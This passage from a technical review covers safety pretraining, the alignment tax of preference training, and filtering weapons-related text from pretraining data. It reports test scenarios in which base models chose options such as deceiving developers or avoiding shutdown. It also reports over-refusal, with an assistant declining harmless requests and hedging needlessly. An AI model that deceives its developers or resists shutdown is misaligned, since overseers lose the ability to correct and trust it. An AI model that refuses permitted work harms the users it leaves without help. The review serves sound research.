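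*Introspective X Training* (2026) directly compares labelling with filtering, for quality instead of toxicity. The researchers graded a mathematics corpus in tiers and trained models on the best tier alone, the best two or the best three, for one to eight passes through the data. They concluded that to get the best performance from a fixed corpus, developers should train on all of it with quality labels. They accept that filtering is effective for suppressing an ability.

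### Tags that warn of harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini and colleagues trained the model to predict a warning tag and then steered it away from text where the tag was likely, instead of starting generation with a marker for good text. They inserted the tag at a random 5% of positions in harmful passages and never in harmless text. At each step of generation, the software considers several continuations, checks how probable the tag would be after each, and discards the half where it is more probable. This takes extra computation for every token.

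The rewritten documents, refusals and moral lessons described earlier had reduced compliance with harmful requests to 20.0%. Adding the tag and the search reduced it to about 8% in the same test. Compliance was about 30% when Maini and colleagues introduced the tag only during fine-tuning of an ordinarily pretrained model. This agrees with Korbak and colleagues' finding that labels work better when used from the start of training, although the two models also differed in their other training data.

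Maini and colleagues report no loss of performance. Averaged over nine benchmarks, the unfiltered model scored 42.8%, the one trained only on the safest text 42.7%, the one with rewritten documents added 43.5%, and the one with refusals and moral lessons added as well 42.9%. They give no benchmark results for the model with the tag, so how the tag and its search affect performance is unknown. The averages give little support to their warning that training only on safe text risks a significant loss of factual knowledge.

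A follow-up by the same group does show such a loss. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of a 600-billion-token run, then added the rewritten and refusal data. The benchmark averages were 37.2%, 36.7%, 35.6% and 36.1%, respectively. Most of the difference came from TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, where the model with the added data from the start scored 12.7% and the one trained only on safe text scored 6.0%. In the earlier study, the corresponding models scored 33.3% and 34.6% on the same test. Because two such similar experiments gave such different results, it is hard to say how much knowledge the safe-only models lost. Sam and colleagues also did not train a model on unfiltered data, so their figures don't show whether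 the added data lowered scores compared with training without any safety intervention.

The best time to start adding the data depended on how the model generated text. With ordinary sampling, the base models were safest when this began after 20% or 60% of training. With the search that avoids the warning tag, starting at the beginning of training was best.

### Adding good examples

*Alignment Pretraining* tests whether models behave badly partly because they have read so much about AI systems that do. It uses neither labels nor preference scores for individual sentences. Its models have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on about 550 billion tokens. In each test scenario, a model chose between two options, one of which was bad, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary base model chose the bad option 45% of the time. A filter that removed most discussion of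 AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, lowered this to 31%. Adding invented documents in which AI systems behave well, about 1% of the data, lowered it to 9%. On questions about topics that the invented documents did not cover, the figures were 40%, 22% and 6%.

The researchers also added documents about AI systems that behave badly, which raised the base model's share of bad choices from 45% to 51%. After post-training, however, this model chose the bad option less often than the ordinary model did. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that bad examples can make a model easier to correct.

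Adding the invented good examples lowered benchmark scores more than filtering did. After post-training, the unfiltered model averaged 49% over seven benchmarks and the filtered one 48%. The model that saw the invented documents throughout averaged 45%, and the models that saw them only in the last tenth or last hundredth of base training averaged 47%. The paper describes MMLU scores as largely unchanged, but they fell from 53% to 47% in both of the late versions. The researchers suggest that the original data mixture had been tuned to do well on several of these benchmarks, so almost any addition would lower the scores. They had the resources for only one training run per version, so it isn't possible to tell how much of a difference of two to four points is due to chance.

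## Preference training after pretraining and the loss of general ability

However a developer prepares the pretraining data, a base model needs post-training before people can use it as an assistant. This stage moves the model away from web text and can lower its scores on tests unrelated to preferences. Two large studies from 2022 came to different conclusions about how serious the loss is. Work from 2025 and 2026 shows that the loss can be very large or close to zero, depending on the training text and how the developer protects the abilities the model already has.

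### Why an assistant has to move away from web text

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares how GPT-3 and InstructGPT, its post-trained version, responded when asked what a list in a short program was for. GPT-3 continued with four multiple-choice options, as an exam page on the web might, while InstructGPT wrote an explanation. Training a model to give explanations makes it assign lower probability to the exam-style continuation, which raises its loss on exam pages but gives users more helpful answers.

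*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. After post-training, Anthropic's models were less than a tenth as likely as before to complete "The CEO was a" with a gendered word such as "father". This adds at least 2.3 nats to the loss on that word, without any loss of knowledge about chief executives.

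A rise in loss can be wanted or unwanted, so researchers usually measure the alignment tax with benchmarks. *SAVeR²* (2026) compares reasoning performance before and after safety training, and *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) averages scores over benchmarks that do not overlap with the preference data.

### Training a model on its own filtered text

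A simple way to detoxify a pretrained model is to continue ordinary next-token training on harmless text. Wang, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models*, had each model write this text itself, a method they call SGEAT. In the best version, the model first wrote documents without a prompt. The researchers cut the least toxic ones in half and used the first halves as prompts for new text. They generated 100,000 documents, kept the 50% that Perspective rated least toxic, and trained the model on that 50% three times.

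They did this with five models of up to 530 billion parameters. In the table, toxic output is again the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts, and accuracy is the average over nine benchmarks. Each cell gives the value before and after training.

| Parameters | Toxic output | Perplexity | Rise in loss (nats) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57% → 30% | 17.76 → 19.55 | 0.10 | 46.7% → 46.3% |
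| 357 million | 58% → 36% | 13.18 → 14.39 | 0.09 | 50.0% → 49.3% |
| 1.3 billion | 59% → 37% | 10.18 → 11.19 | 0.09 | 54.3% → 54.4% |
| 8.3 billion | 59% → 38% | 7.86 → 8.91 | 0.13 | 60.0% → 59.1% |
| 530 billion | 59% → 43% | 6.27 → 7.86 | 0.23 | 64.6% → 62.6% |

The largest model lost the most quality for the smallest reduction in toxicity. Two more passes through the data brought its toxic output down to 39%, about the level of the detoxified 8.3-billion model. But they also raised its loss by 0.43 nats in total and cancelled out the benefit of being 64 times larger, cutting its accuracy to 58.8%, slightly below the smaller model's 59.1%.

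Training fewer parameters helped. Adapters are small layers added to a network whose original parameters stay fixed. With adapters, the 530-billion-parameter model reached 41% toxic output and 63.3% accuracy, and its loss rose by only 0.14 nats.

Perplexity rose similarly on the harmless part of the test text, so the models had also become worse at predicting ordinary text. Yet accuracy barely changed in the smaller models. The way the models generated their training text may explain this. At each step, the software excluded the least likely tokens, which together made up about a tenth of the probability. The resulting documents probably contained fewer rare words than web text, so a model trained on them would learn to expect fewer. Training the 1.3-billion-parameter model on harmless web documents instead raised the loss by only 0.02 nats, which fits this explanation, but left toxic output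 higher, at 43%.

Steering reduced general ability much more. DExperts, which adjusts each prediction using one model trained on harmless text and another trained on toxic text, cut the 1.3-billion-parameter model's toxic output to 18%. It also raised the loss by 0.67 nats and lowered accuracy to 46.2%, about the level of the untreated 126-million-parameter model.

SGEAT raised perplexity fairly equally across groups of people. Wang, Ping and colleagues point out that perplexity rose most on sentences about Hispanic Americans, from 15.6 to 17.2. But it was already highest on those sentences. Log-perplexity rose by 0.10 nats for this group, compared with 0.08 or 0.09 for the other three ethnic groups.

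### InstructGPT and the return of pretraining text

Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3 in three steps. They fine-tuned it on answers written by contractors, trained a reward model on contractors' rankings of different answers, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward. In the last step, training maximised

average of [r(x, y) − β ln(π(y | x) / π_SFT(y | x))] + γ × average of ln π(z).

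Here x is a user's prompt, y is the answer the model writes, and z is a piece of pretraining text. π is the model being trained, and π_SFT is the model after fine-tuning on the contractors' answers.

The first two terms are the reward and the KL penalty described earlier. The penalty keeps answers close to those of the fine-tuned model, not the base model, and makes it harder to exploit flaws in the reward model. The γ term is ordinary language modelling on the pretraining data. The final models used β = 0.02 and γ = 27.8, with eight pretraining examples for every answer. This doubled the length of reinforcement learning, but for the largest model the whole stage needed less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3.

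The table shows results for the model with 175 billion parameters when the prompt included worked examples. Higher is better.

| Benchmark | GPT-3 | Fine-tuned on demonstrations | Reinforcement learning, γ = 0 | With pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| QuAC (questions in dialogue) | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |
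| French to English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (common sense) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Reinforcement learning without pretraining text mixed in lowered scores by 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Mixing in the text reversed all of the loss on SQuADv2 and about three quarters of it on translation and DROP. The recovery was less complete when the prompt contained no examples. In that setting, the DROP score fell from 27.5 to 13.1, and mixing raised it only to 15.2.

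A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute for mixing in pretraining data. When Ouyang and colleagues raised the KL coefficient β to a hundred times its usual value in the 1.3-billion-parameter model, scores on DROP and SQuADv2 never fully recovered, and the reward fell sharply. Both scores recovered when the pretraining loss coefficient γ was 20 or more. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the pretraining data itself is essential for keeping these abilities.

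This may be because the two terms correspond to opposite directions of KL divergence, and so use different texts. The β term uses the model's own answers to customers' prompts. Few of these would involve translating French, so the penalty does little to protect that skill. The γ term uses texts sampled from the pretraining data, which covers far more kinds of text.

Adding pretraining text also brought back some false beliefs common on the web. On TruthfulQA, which asks about popular misconceptions, GPT-3 gave true and informative answers 25% of the time. Reinforcement learning alone raised this to 75%, and adding pretraining text lowered it to 69%. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the figures were 19%, 52% and 29%, so adding pretraining text removed most of the improvement.

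The contractors showed no strong preference between models with and without pretraining text mixed into their preference training. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, so a modest loss of general ability seemed acceptable.

### Whether larger models lose less

Bai and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, without mixing in any pretraining text, and found little or no loss of general ability in the large ones. They tested models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters before and after this training on seven benchmarks, including MMLU, HellaSwag and LAMBADA. Small models got much worse. The two largest, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, improved when the prompt had no examples and stayed level when it did. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) had already reported in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that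 modest interventions did not make large models less capable.

Size alone can't explain why InstructGPT lost so much, since it was more than three times as large as Anthropic's biggest model. The two studies also tested different abilities. InstructGPT's largest losses were in translation and reading comprehension, which none of Anthropic's seven benchmarks tests directly. On HellaSwag, which both studies used, InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 when no pretraining text was mixed into its preference training, whereas Anthropic's large models improved, so the training methods must matter too.

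The apparent effect of model size may also come partly from the data. Bai and colleagues collected feedback on conversations with 52-billion-parameter models, and they note that this text was therefore closer to what large models produce than to what small ones produce.

Some of the gains probably reflect better access to existing abilities. Feedback training improved the programming scores of a 52-billion-parameter model already fine-tuned on code, even though the feedback contained hardly any code. But adding a few code examples to the original model's prompt worked slightly better. The large models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts.

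Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. Doubling the gain in reward therefore took about four times the divergence. As with the theoretical targets described earlier, early gains required less divergence than later gains of the same size.

### Safety training that disrupts reasoning

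Large reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers train such a model to reason and then train it to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses.

They used two datasets. In DirectRefusal, every response is the same short thought followed by a refusal. In SafeChain, the responses contain long chains of thought written by another reasoning model. The first three columns of the table give percentage scores on mathematics or science tests, and the last gives the percentage of 1,000 harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

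| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| after reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| then DirectRefusal | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| then SafeChain | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal almost eliminated harmful answers but made the model worse at mathematics and science than it was before it was trained to reason. The drop on MATH500 was 214 of 500 problems, far too many to be chance. The evidence that SafeChain reduced the model's ability is weaker, because the drop on AIME 2024 was only three of 30 problems.

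Huang and colleagues describe the trade-off as seemingly unavoidable in this sequence of training, but their results for two other reasoning models don't fully support that. Training on SafeChain lowered LIMO32B's GPQA score by 8 points without making the model any safer, as its share of harmful answers went from 29.5% to 30.5%. The same training lowered the score of DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter model by only 1 point and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. A larger DeepSeek model had written SafeChain, so Huang and colleagues suspected that safety training does less harm when the text resembles what the model would write.

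Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, tested this idea on s1.1-7B. They asked the model to restate each safety example's reasoning and answer in its own words, then trained it on the restated versions. If a restatement was too long or commented on the task instead of doing it, they kept the original.

Before safety training, the model averaged 57.8% on four reasoning benchmarks and responded safely to 38.3% of harmful requests, averaged over three tests. The table shows the same averages after training.

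| Safety dataset | Reasoning, original wording | Reasoning, own words | Safety, original wording | Safety, own words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 48.7% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 44.1% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 42.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |

With DirectRefusal, restating the data avoided about three quarters of the loss in reasoning but lowered safety by 3 points. Most of the loss therefore came from how the examples were written, not from learning to refuse. Xie and colleagues also found that reasoning got worse the further training moved the model from its original distribution. The experiment doesn't show which feature of the original text caused the harm. DirectRefusal's short, fixed thought may have taught the model to end its reasoning early.

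The benchmark scores may understate a model's ability. The untreated reasoning model scored 28.7% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while an ordinary Qwen model of similar size scored 57.4%. The difference in ability is probably smaller than this. Answers were limited to 5,000 tokens, including the chain of thought, so the reasoning model may often have reached the limit before finishing. A lower score after safety training may likewise reflect a problem with answer length or format rather than a loss of ability.

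Xie and colleagues found that as few as ten examples were enough to make the model refuse effectively. Larger amounts of safety data in the original wording reduced general ability more, so a developer can probably limit the loss by using less of it.

### Ways to protect older abilities

InstructGPT's pretraining mix is a form of replay, meaning that the developer keeps training on old data while teaching something new. Another remedy needs no further training. Model averaging combines the parameters from before and after preference training:

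θ = (1 − a) × θ_before + a × θ_after,

where a is a number between 0 and 1 that the developer can choose by testing several values. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Lin and colleagues compared several remedies for losses in translation, reading comprehension and question answering, and that merging models worked best. Some of the loss remained.

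*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) treats the tax as forgetting caused by successive stages of training, and changes the updates themselves. Let g be the gradient of the safety loss and h the gradient of the loss on general text. In its simplest form, the method replaces g with

g − [(g · h) / (h · h)] h.

This removes the part of the safety update that would change the loss on general text. The remaining update is at right angles to h, so a very small step leaves that loss unchanged. Larger steps can still harm general ability, and the method protects only the abilities that the general text covers.

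On-policy distillation trains a student model on its own texts, using a teacher model's probabilities as the target. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection, the company behind Beam, used this method to merge the two copies mentioned earlier. One copy served as the reasoning teacher, specialised in reasoning and coding, and the other as the alignment teacher, specialised in safety and conversation. The student wrote an answer to each task. At every token, training reduced the KL divergence from the student to the teacher chosen for that task. The reasoning teacher supervised all mathematics and coding tasks, the alignment teacher supervised all safety tasks, and the two shared tasks such as following detailed instructions.

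The merged model scored 96.9% on AIME 2026, compared with 97.3% for the reasoning teacher, and 90.0% on GPQA, compared with 90.2%. Coding results were mixed, falling from 43.4% to 40.2% on one benchmark and rising from 62.2% to 67.1% on another. On instruction following, the merged model scored 79.3%, compared with 77.3% for the alignment teacher. Supervised fine-tuning on examples from both teachers had not matched their performance.

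These results suggest that a large model can now gain an assistant's behaviour with almost no loss in reasoning. They don't isolate the effect of distillation, because the student also received additional training. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation methods, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

### What perplexity on web text can detect

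Preference training can remove knowledge, make a model overconfident, reduce the variety of what it writes, or lead it to refuse harmless requests. Perplexity on web text is a poor measure of some of these effects.

A fact usually affects only a few tokens, so forgetting it hardly changes the average loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends testing for a missing ability by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. If the ability returns, training had suppressed it rather than erased it. InstructGPT's results on DROP illustrate the difference. After fine-tuning on demonstrations, the score without examples had fallen from 27.5 to 15.8, but with examples it was 35.9, slightly above GPT-3's 35.3. After reinforcement learning without pretraining text, the score was only 27.8 even with examples, so the examples did not reverse all of the decline.

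Calibration is the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. Perplexity detects overconfidence in next-token predictions well. Suppose a model chooses between two words and is right 70% of the time. If it gives its choice a probability of 0.7, its average loss is 0.61 nats. If it always gives 0.99, the loss is 1.39 nats at the same accuracy. But perplexity on web text does not measure whether an assistant admits it doesn't know something.

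Preference training can improve that kind of calibration. Beam's alignment teacher received a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining to answer and 0 for a wrong answer, so answering had the higher expected reward only if the chance of being right was above one half. The *Beam Model Technical Report* reports that confident errors fell during training while accuracy on questions the model could already answer stayed about the same. A poorly chosen reward can instead make a model too cautious. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. They suspect that their contractors, who had instructions to reward humility, rated such hedging too highly.

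Perplexity also rises when a model comes to assign low probability to much of what people write, and including pretraining text in the training can prevent some of this narrowing. One of InstructGPT's bias tests compared the probabilities a model assigned to two similar sentences, with an entropy of 1 bit meaning that they were equal. The average entropy was 0.41 bits for GPT-3, 0.24 after fine-tuning on demonstrations, and 0.41 for the final model trained with pretraining text. Low perplexity is still a poor guide to what a model writes, as noted earlier, so checking for repetitive answers requires sampling many of them.

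Over-refusal is a natural risk of preference training, and it can leave perplexity unchanged because web pages contain few requests addressed to an assistant. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on judgements of harmlessness did much worse than chance at predicting which answers people found helpful. Larger reward models handled the conflict between the two goals better. When harmlessness counted ten times as much in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest model and 1.5% in the largest.

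Detecting over-refusal requires a separate test set of harmless requests. Beam refused or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests, but it also failed to comply with 18.5% of harmless ones. Other unhelpful habits can also spread beyond the training tasks. After training on customer-service tasks that required follow-up questions, Beam's alignment teacher began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversations. Its developers reduced the habit by lowering the reward for needless questions and for answers that withheld help without good reason.

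## Removing documents about dangerous weapons knowledge, 2025

Preference training can teach a model to refuse questions about weapons, but the knowledge stays in its parameters. Two studies from August 2025 tried to keep it out by deleting documents before pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* is from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, and the other study is from Anthropic. Both reduced the targeted knowledge and found little or no loss elsewhere, though their tests could have missed a moderate loss in biology and chemistry.

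### A narrower target than toxicity

A thorough toxicity filter deletes much ordinary text, as the strictest DeepMind filter did, but weapons knowledge is specialised and appears in a small share of documents, most of them technical. A model trained on perfectly filtered data would fail questions about weapons but do as well as before on everything else.

A filter for weapons knowledge is likely to make most of its mistakes in the neighbouring sciences of virology, immunology and medicine, because a paper about how a virus spreads is useful for developing vaccines as well as for causing harm. These subjects are such a small part of the web that researchers have to test them separately.

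To avoid publishing dangerous material, both studies used WMDP as a substitute. Its multiple-choice questions cover knowledge that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. The biology part has 1,273 questions with four options each, so random guessing would get about 25% right.

### How *Deep Ignorance* filtered 410 million documents

*Deep Ignorance* trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from 410 million English web pages. The final stage used 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text, half from web pages and half from scientific papers, encyclopedia articles and examples of following instructions.

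The first filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from about 15,000 papers on the benchmark's subjects. It flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms. Many of them are ordinary biology terms, such as "bioinformatics" and "memory B cells". On a labelled test set that included web pages, the filter flagged 98% of the documents it was meant to catch, but these made up only 44% of everything it flagged.

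The second filter was a small classifier that ran only on the flagged documents. The team preferred deleting too much to missing something, so they set its threshold at 0.0105. This removed a document if any part had more than about a 1% estimated chance of containing the targeted content.

They combined the two filters in several ways:

- The strong filter used the keyword list alone and deleted everything it flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those in the final stage.
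- The weak filter also deleted 8.42% of the pretraining documents, but added the classifier in the final stage, where it deleted 4.96%. The team filled the gap with documents that the list had flagged and the classifier had cleared, so that the share of scientific text stayed about the same.
- An extra-weak filter used both steps throughout, with the classifier's threshold at 0.5. It deleted only 0.94% of the pretraining documents and 2.02% of those in the final stage.

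Comparing the first and last of these filters gives a rough idea of how much harmless text the keyword list removed. The classifier rated only about one in nine of the flagged pretraining documents as more likely than not to contain dangerous weapons knowledge.

Building the two-step filter and running it on all the data took 0.83% as much computation as training the model, and the weak filter took 0.61%. About half of the two-step filter's computation went into generating examples to train the classifier. That amount need not grow with the corpus, so the percentage should be lower for larger training runs.

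All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so the filtered models saw some text twice. The strong filter's model repeated about 9% of the remaining text if the deleted documents were of average length, and more if they were longer, as technical documents may be. Such mild repetition probably did little harm. But the team did not train a model on data with a random 8% deleted, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of repetition from the effect of losing biology text.

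### General benchmarks hardly moved

In the table, PIQA tests common sense about physical objects. The last two columns give results on WMDP's biology questions, where a lower score is better. In the multiple-choice version, the prompt includes all four options. In the separate-answer version, the software computes the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the other options, then picks the most probable.

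| Filter | MMLU | PIQA | LAMBADA | HellaSwag | WMDP, multiple choice | WMDP, separate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 44.9% | 76.4% | 47.1% | 55.8% | 43.0% | 36.3% |
| extra weak | 44.1% | 77.0% | 46.9% | 55.3% | 38.0% | 29.4% |
| weak | 44.8% | 76.9% | 54.1% | 55.8% | 34.0% | 26.8% |
| strong | 43.2% | 75.7% | 47.3% | 55.9% | 35.4% | 24.4% |

The model trained with the strong filter scored no better than chance when it had to judge each answer separately, but in the multiple-choice version it kept more than half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. Some of this may be skill at taking tests, since always picking the longest answer gets 46% on the full set of questions. The team had therefore dropped 405 questions that three other language models could all answer from the choices alone, but subtler clues may remain. The team also checked whether the filtered models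 were less used to the multiple-choice format. Further training on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents raised the scores of the unfiltered model and the model trained with the weak filter by 2 points each, so the gap between them was probably a real difference in knowledge.

The strong filter lowered the average score on the four general benchmarks by 0.5 points, and the weak filter raised it by 1.8. Nearly all of the weak filter's gain came from LAMBADA, where scores were very unstable in this experiment. According to EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered* model page, the unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63.0% before the final stage of training to 47.1% after it. Without LAMBADA, the weak filter raised the average by 0.1 points and the strong filter lowered it by 0.8.

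*Deep Ignorance* reports in its summary a slight decline on MMLU with the strong filter. The drop was 1.7 points and may be partly chance. Before the final stage, the model trained with the keyword list alone scored 0.7 points above the unfiltered model. Another model scored 1.8 points below the unfiltered one, even though it had lost less text because a classifier cleared some of what the list had flagged. The paper also gives two MMLU scores for the unfiltered model, 44.9% and 45.7%. The weak filter's deficit is 0.1 points against the first and about 1 point against the second. Each setting had only one training run, so differences of one or two points are hard to interpret.

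The extra-weak filter seems to offer the best trade-off. It achieved about 60% of the strong filter's reduction in the average WMDP score while deleting one-ninth as many pretraining documents. The researchers were surprised that deleting so much harmless text did so little damage, and came to see filtering too little as the more common problem. They also expect better classifiers to remove the same knowledge while deleting much less text.

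### Harmless biology is harder to judge

The team scored two parts of MMLU separately to check whether filtering had damaged knowledge related to the removed material. One part was high-school and college biology. The other was 53 of the 57 subjects, leaving out biology, virology and medical genetics. *Deep Ignorance* plots both results as bars without printed numbers and describes the effects on general ability as minor.

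The biology part has only about 450 questions, so each score has a margin of error of nearly 5 points in either direction. The test could detect a collapse in the model's knowledge of biology, but not a loss of two or three points.

If the strong filter's 1.7-point drop on MMLU is real, biology can't account for most of it. The four subjects the team counted as related to biology make up about 5% of MMLU questions, so accuracy on them would have to fall by 33 points to explain the whole drop. Some of the rest may come from medicine. The team counted clinical knowledge, anatomy and nutrition as unrelated to biology, but the filter's keyword list includes medical terms such as "immunosuppressive therapies".

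In the team's experience, replacing deleted documents with other biology text prevents most of the loss of harmless knowledge. The weak filter's higher MMLU score is consistent with this, but could also be due to chance. The researchers warn that deleting so much data could affect a model in ways that standard benchmarks do not measure.

### Anthropic's paired models

In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic targeted a wider range of text, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered data and the other on filtered data. They drew the filtered set from a larger pool, so both models saw the same number of examples.

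This design rules out a smaller amount of data as a cause of lost quality, leaving only the effect of which documents are missing. The result therefore applies to developers who have enough spare text to replace what they remove. A developer who already uses all the suitable text would have to repeat some of it or train for a shorter time, and the experiment doesn't show how that would affect quality.

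Chen and colleagues compared six ways of recognising harmful documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the most accurate on their test set, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so they tried it as a second step after the small model. This two-step filter slightly raised the trained model's score on harmful questions, whereas filtering with the small model alone lowered it. Chen and colleagues suspect that the test documents, which were language models' answers to exam questions, were too different from real training documents. Accuracy on such a test set therefore may not predict how a filter will affect the trained model.

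Their harmful-knowledge test used multiple-choice questions from WMDP. The unfiltered model got 33.7% right and the filtered one 30.8%, with an error of ±0.4 on each. Chen and colleagues express the change relative to chance:

score = (accuracy with filter − chance) / (accuracy without filter − chance)

= (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67.

The filter therefore removed 33% of the model's lead over guessing, although accuracy fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Subtracting chance makes sense because a model with no knowledge of the subject would still get 25%, but it magnifies the uncertainty when the lead is small. If the ±0.4 is a standard error, the reduction could plausibly be between 22% and 44%. By the same formula, the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 42% of the lead on that paper's harder selection of biology questions, and the weak filter removed 50%.

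For prose and computer code, Chen and colleagues used perplexity:

score = 2 − (perplexity with filter / perplexity without filter).

If perplexity rises from 10 to 10.2, the ratio is 1.02 and the score is 0.98. A score of 1 means no change, and a score of 0 means perplexity has doubled. For small changes, the score falls by about as much as the loss rises in nats per token, so a score of 0.98 means the loss rose by about 0.02 nats per token.

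Equal scores on the two scales don't mean equal damage. DeepMind's strictest toxicity filter, which raised the loss about as much as shrinking the model to less than a third of its size, would get a perplexity score of 0.66. Anthropic's experiment got almost the same score, 0.67, on harmful questions, but there it reflects a drop of only 2.9 points on an exam the model could barely do. Even a small drop in the perplexity score therefore deserves attention.

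Chen and colleagues trained models with filters of varying strictness. Strict filters most harmed performance in chemistry and biology, as measured by harmless questions from MMLU. Mathematics scores were noisy, falling at some thresholds and rising at others. At a threshold of 0.939, which produced the 33% reduction, they found no significant drop on prose, code, mathematics, chemistry and biology, or MMLU as a whole.

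### What "no significant drop" can establish

Chance could explain a drop that isn't statistically significant. The true loss may be zero or too small for the test to detect, and a more precise test can rule out smaller losses.

There is fairly strong evidence that this filter did little harm to the models' ability to predict prose and code unrelated to weapons. Perplexity averages over many tokens, so it can reveal small changes, and the two models in each pair trained on equal amounts of data.

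The evidence for chemistry and biology is much weaker. MMLU has about 750 high-school and college questions in the two subjects. If the unfiltered model got 35% of them right, 10 points above chance, and the filter removed a third of that margin, as it did for harmful knowledge, accuracy would fall by 3.3 points. The standard error of the difference would be about 2.5 points if the two models' errors were independent, so this loss would not be statistically significant. The actual comparison was probably somewhat more precise, because both models answered the same questions. Still, a filter could substantially reduce knowledge of the most closely related harmless subjects without such a test showing a significant loss.

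Choosing a threshold from several also makes the result look better. If Chen and colleagues chose 0.939 after seeing the scores, they may have picked a threshold where scores on the harmless tests happened to be good. Training new pairs of models at that threshold would show whether the result holds.

A confidence interval is more informative because it shows how large the loss could plausibly be. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) gives one for models trained on protein sequences instead of text. The researchers filtered out viral proteins, then gave the filtered and unfiltered models the same further training. They measured quality by how well each model's ranking of proteins agreed with laboratory results, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. On viral proteins, the unfiltered model scored 0.063 higher (95% confidence interval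 0.033 to 0.097). On other proteins, it scored 0.010 higher (−0.007 to 0.029). Filtering may therefore have caused no loss on other proteins, but the loss could also be nearly half as large as the intended loss on viral proteins.

Model size is a further limitation, because a small model that knows little advanced biology has little to lose, which can make a filter look more precise than it is. Anthropic describes its models only as medium-sized, and the unfiltered one scored less than 9 points above chance on the harmful questions. The unfiltered model in *Deep Ignorance* got 43% on the harder selection of biology questions, compared with 65% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model of similar size that Meta had trained on far more text. A stronger model might lose advanced knowledge that neither study could measure, and might also learn more about the filtered subject from documents the filter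 missed.

### Filtering compared with later safeguards

*Deep Ignorance* compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal activations when a dangerous topic comes up. Circuit breaking worked at least as well as filtering on ordinary tests. The best version lowered the unfiltered model's WMDP scores to 27.4% on multiple choice and 24.4% when each answer was scored separately. MMLU fell by 2.2 points, but the average of the four general benchmarks rose slightly. A simpler version reduced general performance more, lowering HellaSwag by 5.3 points.

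Filtered models resisted later retraining on the removed subject better than models with these other safeguards. The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, so a developer who controls access to a model could provide the missing knowledge only to trusted scientists.

Combining filtering with circuit breaking can lower benchmark scores more than using either alone. The strong filter with the simpler version of circuit breaking lowered MMLU by 5.5 points and HellaSwag by 7.7. With the better version, MMLU fell by 2.8 points and HellaSwag did not fall.

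Developers already use filters of this kind. OpenAI reports that it filtered harmful content, especially hazardous biological knowledge, from the training data of its openly released gpt-oss models, reusing filters from GPT-4o. When *Deep Ignorance* appeared, no leading developer had said precisely how much text its filters removed or how well they worked, so outsiders could not estimate how much quality a commercial model lost to filtering.

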